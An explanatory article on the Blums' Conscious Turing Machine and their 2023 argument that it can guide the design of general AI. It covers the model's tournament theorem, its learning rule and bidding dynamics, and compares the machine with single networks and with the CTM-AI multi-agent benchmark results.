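# Lenore and Manuel Blum's 2023 Paper on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence

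## The paper and the machine it builds on

The Conscious Turing Machine (CTM) is a mathematical model that Lenore and Manuel Blum designed to explain consciousness. In it, millions of processors compete to broadcast one short message at a time to all the others. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they argue that the model is also a guide to building artificial general intelligence, meaning an agent able to understand or learn any intellectual task that humans or other animals can.

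Manuel Blum won the Turing Award and helped found complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. Lenore Blum is a mathematician who, with Mike Shub and Steve Smale, built a theory of computation over the real and complex numbers.

The Blums posted the preprint on 30 March 2023 under the label "Viewpoint". The journal *Engineering* published it that June in its "Views & Comments" section (volume 25, issue 6, pages 12–16). It is a short opinion piece that reports no experiments and proves no new theorems. For the formal definitions, the Blums refer readers to two of their earlier papers, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2021) and *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* (PNAS, 2022). They acknowledge Carnegie Mellon University, a sabbatical at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, and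 "a generous gift" from the company UniDT, which had also supported their earlier work.

### Baars's theatre

The CTM is a modified version of global workspace theory, which the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to that theory, information is conscious when it becomes available to many unconscious processes at once. Baars compared the mind to a theatre, where actors perform on a lit stage, which stands for working memory, to a large audience of unconscious processors in the dark. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later developed a neural version of the theory, called the global neuronal workspace.

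Baars wrote that the theatre's audience members consult among themselves about whom to send to the stage, but Blum and Blum point out that he did not explain how they do this. Most of the mathematics in the CTM is devoted to answering that question, which matters a great deal to a computer scientist.

### The parts of the machine

Formally, the CTM has seven components: a short-term memory, a long-term memory, an "Up-Tree", a "Down-Tree", links, input and output. The short-term memory is the stage, a buffer that holds one message and broadcasts it but does no computing. The long-term memory is the audience, a collection of more than ten million processors. The Blums take that figure from the estimated number of cortical columns in the human brain. The Up-Tree runs the competition for the stage, and the Down-Tree carries the broadcast back to every processor. A central clock ticks about ten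 times a second.

Each processor in the CTM is a random-access machine, which is closer to an ordinary computer than a Turing machine is, and has its own memory and learning algorithms. Some processors start with a speciality and others acquire one. Although the CTM is not a standard Turing machine, as its name might suggest, the Blums took from Alan Turing the ambition to capture a large subject in a very simple formal device.

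Processors communicate in chunks. Blum and Blum define a chunk in the PNAS article as a list of six items:

- the address of the processor that produced it
- the time at which it did so
- the gist, which is the content
- the weight, a positive or negative number that the processor gives the gist
- the intensity, which starts as the size of the weight without its sign
- the mood, which starts as the weight with its sign

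The size of the weight is the processor's estimate of the gist's importance, and the sign marks the gist as good or bad news. A gist has to be short, roughly a line or two of English, because the circuits that run the competition must handle each chunk within one tick.

Brainish is the inner language of gists, and it combines words, images, sounds and sensations. A gist might be a question, the rough idea of a proof, a sketch of a sunset or the pain of a torn ligament. The Blums describe what Brainish must be able to express, but they left constructing it to Paul Liang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon.

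At birth no two processors are directly connected, so everything they exchange has to pass over the stage. Suppose processor A gets a question broadcast, processor B gets an answer broadcast, and A acknowledges the answer as useful. If this happens often enough, a link forms between A and B, and they can then exchange chunks without using the stage. The Blums use links to explain how skills such as riding a bicycle become automatic. They don't link all the processors at the outset because ten million processors would need about 10¹⁴ links, while the brain has fewer than 10¹¹ neurons.

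Sensors pass information from the environment directly to particular processors, and other processors send commands directly to actuators such as limbs. A special processor, the Model-of-the-World processor, builds simplified models of the surroundings and of the CTM itself, and uses them to plan and predict. It also labels the parts of its models as "self" or "not self". If an arm consistently moves immediately after the CTM broadcasts a certain thought, the processor labels the arm as self.

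In a familiar example from the Blums' papers, you meet a woman at a party and cannot remember her name. A processor submits the question "What's her name?", which wins the competition and is broadcast to all the other processors. One of them responds that the name may begin with S, and that chunk then reaches the stage. Half an hour later, another processor submits "Tina" with a high weight, and the name comes to mind. No component had any information about which processor held the answer.

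The CTM differs from Baars's model mainly in having no central executive, a component that directs the others. The Blums read Baars's model as having one, but the CTM doesn't need it because ordinary processors can do its work. The Blums planned to demonstrate this in three appendices to a monograph with their son Avrim, which was still in preparation in 2023. Baars's model also passes inputs and outputs through working memory, while in the CTM they bypass the stage. The CTM's stage holds exactly one chunk, while psychologists estimate that human short-term memory holds from three or four up to about seven. Blum and Blum gave three reasons in 2021 for using a single chunk: it keeps all processors on the same information, shows that the model works even in this extreme case, and keeps the model simple.

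### The competition

At every tick, each processor submits a chunk to a knockout tournament. Each round eliminates half the chunks, so a tournament among ten million processors takes about 24 rounds. At ten ticks a second, a winning chunk takes about 2.4 seconds to get from its processor to the stage and out to the audience. But a new tournament starts at every tick, so a new winner still arrives ten times a second.

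This tournament differs from one in tennis or chess because each match is decided at random, with a chunk's chance of winning proportional to its score, and because the winner carries the sum of both scores into the next round.

Suppose four chunks have importance 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the first two meet in one match and the last two in another. In the first match, the 1 wins with probability 1/4 and the 3 with probability 3/4, and whichever wins advances with a score of 4. In the second, the 4 wins with probability 4/12 and the 8 with probability 8/12, and whichever wins advances with a score of 12. The winner of the first match then wins the final with probability 4/16, and the winner of the second with probability 12/16. Each chunk's chance of reaching the stage is its probability of winning its first match multiplied by its probability of then winning the final. The last column of the table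 repeats the calculation for a different draw.

| Importance | 1 meets 3, 4 meets 8 | 1 meets 8, 3 meets 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 × 4/16 = 1/16 | 1/9 × 9/16 = 1/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 × 4/16 = 3/16 | 3/7 × 7/16 = 3/16 |
| 4 | 4/12 × 12/16 = 4/16 | 4/7 × 7/16 = 4/16 |
| 8 | 8/12 × 12/16 = 8/16 | 8/9 × 9/16 = 8/16 |

The seating makes no difference, and the reason is a cancellation. Let a chunk have score f, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the totals it carries after each win, up to S, the total of all the scores in the tournament. Its chance of winning every match is

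(f/s₁) × (s₁/s₂) × … × (sₕ₋₁/S) = f/S.

The general theorem is that a chunk reaches the stage with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores. The 2021 paper works through a similar case with four chunks and gives a one-line proof, treating the theorem as self-evident from the example.

The theorem requires the function that assigns scores to be additive, meaning that the score a winner carries upward must equal the sum of the two scores in the match. Intensity is additive, because the winner's intensity becomes the sum of both intensities. So is intensity plus a constant times mood, for any constant between −1 and +1. The size of the mood alone is not additive. If chunks with weights of +100 and −100 meet in the first round, their moods add up to zero, and the winner then loses to any rival with a score above zero. The Blums give the example of spotting a ten-dollar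 bill on the ground just as somebody else picks it up. You would be conscious of neither the pleasure nor the disappointment.

Scoring each chunk by its original weight throughout also fails. In the longer preprint of the PNAS article, Blum and Blum (2022) imagine a draw with N processors. The half on the left all have equally heavy chunks, while the half on the right have one chunk of that same weight and otherwise negligible ones. The heavy chunk on the right reaches the stage almost half the time, whereas each chunk on the left gets there with probability 1/N.

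In an ordinary knockout, where the higher score always wins, the chunk with importance 8 would reach the stage every time and the other three never would. The Blums tried deterministic rules and gave them up. If the higher score always wins but the winner still carries the sum, the result depends on how the chunks are paired. With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 4 in that order, the first chunk wins, but if the middle two are swapped, the last one wins. The Blums add a second objection in a later paper, *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024). Under a strongest-wins rule, a chunk of value 1,025 would permanently shut out one of value 1,024, whereas the random rule puts each on stage about half the time.

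The second example works only if almost all the other chunks have zero weight. The Blums give each of them a "negligible" value of 1, but their machine has 2²⁴ processors, nearly 17 million. Together, the small chunks outweigh the two large ones by about eight thousand to one, and each large chunk would win roughly once in 16,000 tournaments. The theorem is correct, but in a machine of this size an important message wins reliably only if its score is large compared with the sum of all the others. The definitions allow for this because a processor with nothing to contribute can submit an empty chunk of weight zero, but the processors have to use that option.

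### How processors learn what their chunks are worth

The theorem guarantees that chunks reach the stage in proportion to the importance their own processors give them, so a processor that overrates its chunks would get more than its share. To guard against this, every processor runs the sleeping experts algorithm. The name comes from machine learning, where an "expert" is a simple predictor and a sleeping one abstains.

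In Blum and Blum's 2021 version, each processor records the chunks it submits and waits for feedback from broadcasts, links or sensors. If the chunk that reached the stage was right, nothing changes. If it was wrong and the processor's own chunk was right, the processor multiplies the intensity it gives its chunks by 3/2. If both were wrong, the processor corrects its error as far as it can and halves that intensity. One increase and one decrease leave the intensity at three quarters of its original value. The longer 2022 preprint doubles or halves the intensity instead, so one increase and one decrease cancel out.

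In the party example, the processor that suggested S becomes quieter and the one that supplied "Tina" becomes louder. The Blums also give a spelling example, in which one processor holds the rule "i before e except after c" and another holds the spelling of "caffeine". Each time the misspelling reaches the stage, the "caffeine" processor raises its intensity, until it overrides the rule and the misspelling stops.

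All of this depends on processors eventually learning which of them was right. That is easy for the spelling of a word and much harder for a question that never gets clear feedback. The Blums cite the machine-learning literature to support the claim that processors end up neither too timid nor too assertive. They also note that researchers in that field usually treat these algorithms as central procedures, whereas in the CTM each processor has to correct itself.

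### Awareness by definition, and feeling

The Blums define conscious awareness in the CTM as all processors receiving a broadcast. The definition doesn't mention experience, but it lets the model describe some known conditions, such as blindsight. People with blindsight report that they cannot see, yet they can walk around obstacles. In a CTM with the same condition, visual information travels over links to the processor that controls walking but never reaches the stage, so the machine avoids obstacles without being consciously aware of them.

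In the 2023 paper, the Blums write that their definitions are "merely definitions" and not arguments that the CTM is conscious in the usual sense of the word. They argue separately that it has what they call the "feeling of consciousness", citing the expressive power of Brainish, the global broadcast, the constant cycle of prediction and feedback, and the Model-of-the-World processor, which labels the CTM as conscious in its own models. These are arguments from plausibility. The Blums conceded in 2021 that they could prove nothing mathematically about the feeling without a definition of it, which they did not yet have. In the longer 2022 preprint, they narrow the claim further, to the machine having the feeling that it is conscious, "not that it is conscious".

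In the 2022 and 2023 papers, "conscious awareness" means only that every processor has received the broadcast chunk. In the later *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum call this reception "conscious attention" and use "conscious awareness" for subjective experience.

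## The Blums' case for the machine as a guide to general intelligence

A system with ten million specialised parts has to match each new problem with the parts that can solve it. A directory would help, but somebody has to compile it, and it goes out of date whenever a part learns something or becomes busy. It may also have no entry for a problem that nobody foresaw.

In their 2023 paper, the Blums propose a way for processors to find help without a directory. A processor that doesn't know how to do its task, or which other processors could help, submits a request for help to the competition. If the request reaches the stage, every processor receives it, and those with relevant expertise and spare time submit replies to the same competition. Each reply that reaches the stage may bring in further processors.

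This method's strength is that each processor needs information only about itself, namely whether it can contribute and whether it has time. A new processor can join without registering anywhere, and help can come from processors that no planner would have thought to ask. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum add that a central executive would have to identify which processors had the expertise and resources for each problem as it arose, and that Baars does not explain how it could. They predict that general intelligence does not need a central executive.

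In their 2023 paper, the Blums suggest using some of the CTM's ten million processors to get information from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Wikipedia, Google Translate, Wolfram Alpha, the weather channel, newspapers and HOL Light, a program that generates and checks mathematical proofs. Most of the processors would start without a speciality, and the CTM would train them as it needed them.

### One request, step by step

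The example of the forgotten name shows the method at work. Blum and Blum give a fuller version of it in the later paper, with several intermediate clues:

1. A processor submits the urgent question "What's her name?", which wins the competition and goes out to all the others.
2. Many processors work on it. One of them has a record of meeting the woman in a neuroscience class, and this clue reaches the stage.
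3. The mention of the class prompts another processor to submit that she is interested in consciousness.
4. A third processor submits that her name probably begins with S, which is wrong.
5. Some time later, a fourth submits that T is more likely.
6. The letter T prompts a processor to submit "Tina" with great certainty, and the name reaches the stage.

None of the processors that supplied the early clues had the name, so the machine had to find it by passing clues over the stage, which is slow. Each broadcast takes about 2.5 seconds from submission to reception, so six that each depended on the one before would take at least 15 seconds. The Blums note that a tournament with eight chunks in each match, instead of two, would cut the climb from 2.4 seconds to 0.8. In their story, the name comes an hour later, on the drive home, which is realistic for human memory. An engineer who knew where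 the names were stored would look this one up directly, so the method is useful mainly when nobody knows where to look.

### How to bid for attention

Nobody can answer a request until it reaches the stage. The 2023 paper states only that it will do so "with some probability". In a footnote to the later paper, Blum and Blum add a rule that makes this probability high. The size of the weight that a processor gives its chunk is in effect its bid for the stage. A winning chunk carries the sum of all the bids in its tournament, so every processor receives that total with each broadcast. Call the total S. A processor with an urgent request can bid S itself. As long as the other bids add up to no more than S, the request wins with probability of at least

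S/(S + S) = 1/2.

This uses information that the competition already produces, and it lets a single processor get attention quickly without access to the others' individual bids.

But the rule fails if many processors follow it at once. Suppose k processors each bid S, while the ordinary bids still add up to S. Each request then wins with probability

S/(kS + S) = 1/(k + 1).

With two such requests, each has a 1/3 chance. With nine the chance is 1/10, and with 99 it is 1/100. The bids also escalate. If nine processors bid S, the next total they receive is 10S. If all nine are still waiting and bid that amount, the total becomes 91S, and then 820S the round after. Each round takes 2.5 seconds. By the third round, the ordinary chunks together have a 1 in 820 chance of reaching the stage. These chunks include any answers whose processors have not raised their own bids.

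Inflated bids would take time away from other work as well as space on the stage, because the later paper also uses the size of a chunk's weight to decide how much free time other processors must spend on it. The sleeping experts algorithm can lower the bids of a processor that repeatedly overrates its chunks, but only after feedback. A designer could probably solve the problem by capping bids or making each processor wait a random time before trying again, as some computer networks do, but the footnote contains no such rule.

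### The seven features

Blum and Blum list seven features of the CTM that they claim would be useful in designing an artificial general intelligence, though they write that the CTM is not one itself.

The Blums begin with the point that the machine has no central executive. The stage does not fill that role, because it only relays chunks. They compare the processors to a musical ensemble that plays without a conductor, and admit that this is "unexpected and strange", since orchestras and states generally have leaders.

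The processors also ultimately determine the value of their own contributions. The Blums illustrate this with an admiral who visited the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch's group at MIT in 1959 and told them that the ship with the information, not the flagship, commands the fleet. In the CTM, the competition and the sleeping experts algorithm are meant to make the admiral's remark precise. These are two more of the seven features, and the Blums expect AI designers to be interested in how the processors correct themselves with "no teacher at the head of the class".

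The Blums also use the CTM to explain how a mathematician can feel that she grasps a proof of hundreds of pages all at once. In the CTM, this moment is a chunk with a gist such as "Eureka! I got it." If asked, the processor that sent the chunk can point to an outline of the proof, and each phrase of the outline can point to the steps it depends on.

The later paper makes this more concrete by having a gist consist of up to eight pointers, each to a chunk that the stage has already broadcast and every processor has stored. One chunk can thus lead to 8 others, then to 64, 512 and 4,096, and these four levels would be enough for a long proof. However, the stage would first have to broadcast all 4,681 chunks, which would take almost eight minutes at ten a second even if it broadcast nothing else. The looser 2023 version avoids this delay by leaving the outline inside one processor, but then the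 other processors receive only the information that a proof exists. In both versions the chunk can be mistaken, as a mathematician's feeling of insight can be, so another processor still has to check the proof.

World models are the sixth item on the list. The Blums want them for planning and testing, and for telling fiction from nonfiction and living things from nonliving ones. In the later paper they describe how a CTM corrects such a model. An infant CTM cries and its mother comes, so it labels her as part of itself. It removes the label after she sometimes fails to come. This is a plausible way to learn the limits of one's body, but the Blums do not give an algorithm for building models of harder subjects, such as an economy or a chemical reaction.

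The whole proposal has the same gap. In 2021, Blum and Blum called the processors the "heavy lifters" and wrote that they did not focus on developing them. They also reported that whenever they wanted to account for another property of consciousness, they could add a suitable processor without changing the basic model. This is convenient for a theory of consciousness, but someone trying to build general intelligence would still have to do most of the difficult work, which is in developing the processors. The CTM contributes a way of connecting them.

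The last feature is self-explanation, the CTM's ability to answer questions about how and why it acted. This ability depends on how much of its work reaches the stage.

### Proofs and shrimp

In the 2023 paper, the Blums give two examples of work the processors might do together. The first is mathematics, for which they call the CTM "ideal". One processor suggests an approach to a proof, a second estimates whether it will work, a third outlines a proof, and a fourth points out any problems in the outline. The Blums mention that Tom Hales used HOL Light to verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres.

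The design suits mathematics well because a proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid, and the processors that suggested a bad approach or overrated its chances can learn from the result. The Blums describe this division of labour but do not test it, and a conventional program could call the same four components in a fixed order. The CTM would have an advantage if the useful idea came from a fifth processor that nobody had thought to include in the conventional program.

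The second example is harder because it has no proof checker. The Blums compare three sources on whether shrimp is healthy to eat. A frozen-food industry association says it is, but its commercial interest makes it suspect. Another source disagrees because shrimp contains a lot of cholesterol. The third is a 1996 study by Elizabeth De Oliveira e Silva and colleagues in the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition*. The Blums paraphrase it as finding that shrimp is healthy because its cholesterol is "the healthy LDL kind". They consider this the strongest case so far because the study's author belongs to a respected university and the journal is refereed.

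The paraphrase is wrong. The CDC's *LDL and HDL Cholesterol and Triglycerides* explains that LDL is the "bad" cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease and stroke, and that HDL is the "good" one. Swapping the letters would not fix the sentence, because LDL and HDL are particles that carry cholesterol through the blood, not kinds of cholesterol in food.

The study itself reached a more limited conclusion. According to Rockefeller University's announcement of the results, *Shrimp OK for Heart Healthy Diets*, the researchers gave 18 healthy adults three low-fat diets in random order, each for three weeks. One included about 300 grams of shrimp a day, another included two eggs a day, and the baseline diet had neither.

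| Change from the baseline diet | Shrimp | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | +7.1% | +10.2% |
| HDL | +12.1% | +7.6% |

Shrimp raised the harmful LDL, but it raised the protective HDL by a larger percentage. It also lowered triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The researchers concluded that people with normal cholesterol levels could include steamed shrimp in a low-fat diet. The Blums' "yes" is therefore roughly right for these people, but their reason for it is the opposite of what the study found.

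The same mistake appears in the March preprint and the printed version. It is a small slip in a five-page comment, but it exposes a weakness in the method that the example is meant to illustrate. The university and the journal were as reputable as the Blums wrote, and the error arose in the retelling, so a processor that ranked claims by their source's reputation would have accepted the mistaken claim. The broadcast offers a better defence, because a processor with information about blood lipids would receive the claim and could submit a correction unprompted. That correction would still have to win the competition, in which every processor sets its own bid. A source's reputation affects the result only if some processor calculates it and adjusts its bid accordingly, and the Blums do not explain how a processor would do that.

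### Ten broadcasts a second

The most obvious objection to the design is that ten million processors share a stage that holds one chunk. If they all bid equally and there are ten tournaments a second, each processor reaches the stage on average once in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Since the draw is random, a processor has a 37% chance of not reaching the stage at all in that time. The later paper has 2²⁴ processors and a lifetime of 2³⁴ ticks, or 68 years, so equal bids would bring each processor to the stage about 1,024 times in a lifetime.

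The Blums' reply, that bids are very unequal, is a good one. If a hundred processors bid equally and the rest submit empty chunks, each of the hundred reaches the stage about every ten seconds. Links also take over the routine traffic, which leaves the stage free for whatever is new.

Still, the argument for general intelligence depends on how the machine handles new problems. Processors that have never worked together have no links and must send all their requests, clues and corrections over the stage. Gists are at most two lines long, so the stage carries no more than about twenty lines a second for all the machine's unfamiliar problems combined. That may be enough for one difficult problem at a time, as in human attention, but it would severely limit a system expected to work on thousands.

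The Blums took the rate of ten ticks a second from the brain's alpha rhythm, but an engineer could use a faster clock. At a thousand ticks a second, the wait with equal bids would fall from 11.6 days to 2.8 hours. However, the machine keeps no directory, so every processor has to receive every broadcast and decide whether it can contribute. Even at ten ticks a second, ten million processors would have to make a hundred million of these decisions each second. If many of the processors were large language models, the decisions could take more computation than the work itself.

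Links create a different difficulty. Information sent over them never reaches the stage, which limits the self-explanation that the Blums list as a feature. In their earlier PNAS article, the Blums wrote that a CTM asked how it arrived at a suggestion could report the part of the conversation that reached the stage, and perhaps not much more. For the rest, it could answer "I don't know". The 2023 paper omits this qualification.

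The processors also keep fewer records in each later version. In 2021 each processor stored all the chunks it received over links, and in 2022 only a selection of them. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* it stores none, because a processor could have millions of links and could not record everything it received. Blum and Blum acknowledge there that this "thwarts" the machine's ability to answer in full. Since links form through repeated success, a CTM would be least able to explain the tasks it had practised most. Even for work that did reach the stage, the explanation would be another chunk that won a competition, and it might come from a processor that did not cause the action.

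### What was new since the PNAS article

Much of the 2023 paper repeats or condenses the previous year's PNAS article. The main differences are in the machine's purpose and its processors.

| Subject | PNAS, 2022 | *Engineering*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal machine and theorem | Defined and stated | Summarised, with references |
| Central executive | None | None, now presented as an advantage for general intelligence |
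| Outside programs | Google, Wikipedia, WolframAlpha, AlphaGo | Language models and a proof checker added |
| Other processors | Each has its own expertise | Most start unspecialised |
| General intelligence | Not a goal | The main subject |
| Weighing sources | Absent | The shrimp example |
| Whether one large network is enough | Absent | Discussed |
| Blindsight and free will | Explained in detail | Mentioned in one sentence |
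| Dreams | Explained in detail | Absent |

The unspecialised processors have a precedent in the 2021 paper, where Blum and Blum assumed that the machine would always have an unused processor available for a new task. The request for help also has a precedent in the PNAS article, where they used an exchange of questions and answers to explain how links form, and described a CTM playing chess, in which the question "What move should I make?" reaches the stage and various processors suggest moves. The chess example helped explain why the machine would feel it had free will, so it only had to resemble human experience. In 2023 the same exchange became a method of solving problems, so it has to work at least as well as other methods.

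## The rival views: one large network, or a team with a manager

The two obvious alternatives to the CTM for building general intelligence are a single network large enough to solve every problem itself and a team of specialised programs run by a manager. The Blums discuss the single network in their 2023 paper, and they reject the manager because it would need too much information about its team. They tested neither alternative at the time, but later experiments are relevant to both.

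### The case for a single network

Blum and Blum cite two pieces of research for the opposing case. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2023, reported "sparks" of general intelligence, and regarded the model as an early AGI. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues described "emergent modularity", in which specialised parts form inside a network during training without anyone designing them. If that happens at a large enough scale, one network could have the CTM's division of labour without its tournament or stage.

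The Blums concede that deep learning alone may turn out to be enough. In their March preprint, they add "but we doubt it". The printed version omits those words, although its arguments against relying on a single network are almost unchanged.

One of these arguments comes from neuroscience. The Blums cite Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley, who reported in 2016 that people with global aphasia, a near-total loss of language, can still add and subtract, solve logic problems and think about another person's thoughts. In healthy adults, the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or music. Mahowald and colleagues drew on this research to argue that language models are good models of language but incomplete models of human thought. They recommended dividing the work between a language system and other components, and preferred to build those components in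 rather than wait for them to emerge. The CTM's processors are components of this kind.

The aphasia cases are good evidence that thought can survive the loss of language in an adult brain. They are weaker evidence about how to build a machine, because damage to one part of a large network that had developed its own internal modules could also remove language and leave arithmetic intact. They also don't support the CTM's most distinctive feature, its lack of a manager, because a language module and a dozen others could work together just as well with a manager as without one.

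### The size argument

The Blums' other argument concerns parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Blum and Blum write that a single network arguably has to grow with the square of the number of problems it must solve, and that the best AIs of 2023 already used about 10¹⁴ parameters. A CTM made of ten million such AIs would need

10⁷ × 10¹⁴ = 10²¹ parameters.

The Blums do not work out the figure for a single network. For ten million times as many problems, the square rule gives

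(10⁷)² × 10¹⁴ = 10²⁸ parameters,

which is ten million times the size of the CTM.

The Blums don't derive the rule, but their phrase "matrix size" suggests a derivation. A layer of a neural network is a matrix with one entry for each connection between an input and an output. Suppose one AI is a matrix with n rows and n columns. Joining N of these AIs into one matrix gives Nn rows and Nn columns, and so N²n² entries. The AIs themselves fill only N blocks of n² entries each. The other entries are connections between AIs, and a designer can leave most of them out, as the Blums did in the CTM when they decided not to link every pair of processors. They are therefore comparing a team with few connections to a network with every possible connection. A network with few connections would need about 10²¹ parameters, the same as the CTM.

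Simple counting also suggests that the square rule is too steep. If each problem requires a fixed amount of information and each parameter can store a fixed amount, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of problems. Shared skills slow the growth further, since a network that has learned arithmetic can use it for many problems.

The figure of 10¹⁴ is also far above the sizes that developers had disclosed for the leading language models of the time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google's PaLM had 540 billion, so the Blums' figure is about 185 times PaLM's size. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model. Even Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the Blums' figure. A smaller starting figure would shrink both totals by the same factor, so the comparison depends on the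 square rule. Even the CTM's total of 10²¹ parameters would fill a billion one-terabyte drives at one byte per parameter.

### Mathematics from a single agent

In the Blums' 2023 example of mathematical work, separate processors propose and check a proof. The most impressive results in mathematics since then have come from an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI released hundreds of them on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By contrast with the Blums' example, the company said that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

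The model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They conclude from this that the results did not come from swarms of 10,000 agents like those behind earlier results.

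These results are strong evidence that research mathematics does not need a large team of specialised processors. One agent, without help from millions of others, found proofs that no planner could have laid out in advance.

It is less clear how far the evidence supports a single network, because "a single agent" describes how OpenAI used the model, not how the model works inside. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the architecture. The model might have written each proof in one attempt and then checked it in Lean, or gone through many rounds of proposing and checking. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. If the model did work in rounds, it had something like the Blums' proposing and checking processors, though not necessarily their competition or broadcast.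 Marcus also argued that success in a field where a computer can verify the answers might not carry over to fields where it can't. The Blums' other example, whether shrimp is healthy to eat, comes from one of those fields.

### CTM-AI

The Blums' reply to the case for a manager was only theoretical until Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a working system, described in *CTM-AI*, and compared it with several other ways of organising a team. Both Blums and Paul Liang are among the paper's authors.

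Each processor in CTM-AI is a language model with access to part of the problem. For judging whether a television clip is sarcastic, one processor sees the muted video, another hears the sound and a third reads the transcript. The system then works in rounds:

1. Every processor writes a gist, one or more questions for the others, and a score for its own gist. The score is the sum of relevance and confidence, plus a fifth of a rating for surprise.
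2. A random draw that favours high scores picks one chunk for the stage.
3. If the winning score is above a threshold, the chunk becomes the system's output. Otherwise, every processor receives it and adds it to its memory.
4. The winner forms links with other processors that scored well. Linked processors answer each other's questions, and the next round begins.

In most of the tests, the system runs for at most three rounds. Another model call then turns the winning chunk into a final answer.

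CTM-AI is much simpler than the machine it is based on:

| | CTM | CTM-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Ten million or more | Usually fewer than ten active |
| Inner language | Brainish | English |
| Competition | Knockout tournament | One draw among all chunks |
| Chance of winning | Proportional to score | Softmax of the scores |
| Learning | Sleeping experts algorithm | Notes and links kept during a task |

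The theorem that a chunk's chance of winning is proportional to its score does not hold with the softmax. The softmax divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises the number e to the power of each result, and makes the chances proportional to the values this produces. For two chunks with scores of 1 and 2, the CTM would give chances of 33% and 67%. A softmax gives 27% and 73% at a temperature of 1, while at a temperature of 0.1 the lower-scoring chunk wins only about once in 22,000 draws.

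A score of zero also becomes e⁰, which is 1, so a processor with nothing to contribute can still win. This hardly matters with three processors, but if ten million processors score zero and the temperature is 1, a chunk with the maximum score of 2.2 would win less than once in a million draws. A designer could avoid this by setting a low temperature or leaving processors that score zero out of the draw.

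Dropping the sleeping experts algorithm is a bigger change, because the CTM relies on it to guard against processors that overrate themselves. CTM-AI instead uses a long prompt to instruct each processor to score itself strictly and to reserve scores of 0.9 or more for answers with specific evidence. It doesn't carry over anything it learns about a processor's reliability to the next task.

### CTM-AI against teams with managers

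Yu and colleagues tested CTM-AI and its rivals on four benchmarks, using the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for all of them. In StableToolBench a system must combine several online tools, and in WebArena-Lite it must carry out tasks on websites. MUStARD tests whether it can recognise sarcasm in television clips, and UR-FUNNY tests whether it can recognise humour in TED talks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for the first two benchmarks and macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, for the other two. The average number of model calls per task is in brackets.

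| System | StableToolBench | WebArena-Lite | MUStARD | UR-FUNNY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 32.9 (5.2) | 12.1 (7.7) | 71.7 (1) | 70.8 (1) |
| Majority vote | 38.1 (16.5) | 20.7 (28.6) | 69.3 (3) | 58.7 (3) |
| Central orchestrator | 56.5 (14.7) | 16.4 (38.4) | 55.6 (13) | 54.6 (13) |
| Debate with a judge | 38.0 (32.4) | 17.9 (49.4) | 63.8 (10) | 66.1 (10) |
| MetaGPT (fixed roles) | 46.3 (6.4) | 16.4 (27.4) | 66.1 (6.1) | 62.1 (6.1) |
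| AutoGen (taking turns) | 44.0 (9.4) | 17.9 (47.9) | 71.1 (10.1) | 58.6 (9.9) |
| Mixture-of-Agents (layers) | 58.3 (19.4) | 20.0 (31.3) | 72.0 (10.1) | 67.6 (10.2) |
| CTM-AI | 62.9 (12.5) | 25.1 (38.2) | 72.2 (9.7) | 72.1 (17.0) |

CTM-AI scores highest on all four. On StableToolBench, it beats the central orchestrator by 6.4 points with slightly fewer calls, and it completes almost twice as many tasks as one model alone. Extra calls do not explain that gain, because a majority vote used more calls and completed far fewer tasks.

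The lead on WebArena-Lite is less secure. The benchmark has 171 tasks, so a lead of 4.4 points over the best rival is only seven or eight tasks. Scores of 20.0% and 25.1% also can't both come from whole numbers of tasks out of the same total of 171 or fewer, so either the systems faced different tasks or the figures are averages of some kind.

For sarcasm and humour, a team brings little benefit over one model given all the video and audio. CTM-AI answered about one more question correctly out of 356 on MUStARD, using roughly 10 times as many calls, and about 14 more out of 992 on UR-FUNNY, using roughly 17 times as many. With a different model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, it gained 12 points of accuracy on MUStARD but lost 3.6 on UR-FUNNY because it labelled far fewer examples as funny.

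The orchestrator in these tests is also a weak manager. It splits a task into questions, the other agents answer them separately, and a summariser combines the answers. The orchestrator can't use the answers to ask better questions, whereas CTM-AI can go through three rounds. When Yu and colleagues removed the rounds from CTM-AI, its MUStARD score fell by 6.7 points, more than when they removed the competition (5.6), the links (3.9) or the broadcast (3.5). A manager that could revise its plan after each round would make a fairer comparison.

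Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the manager's effect. On StableToolBench, they replaced the processors' own scores with those of an outside language model. The system then completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 62.9% when the processors scored themselves. Self-scoring therefore works at least as well as central scoring here, which supports the Blums, but the advantage is small, so most of CTM-AI's lead over the orchestrator must come from something else. The researchers also tried picking the lowest-scoring chunk and picking one at random, and both did worse. They do not report a version that always picks the highest-scoring chunk, so it is unknown whether the Blums' lottery works better than a simple ranking.

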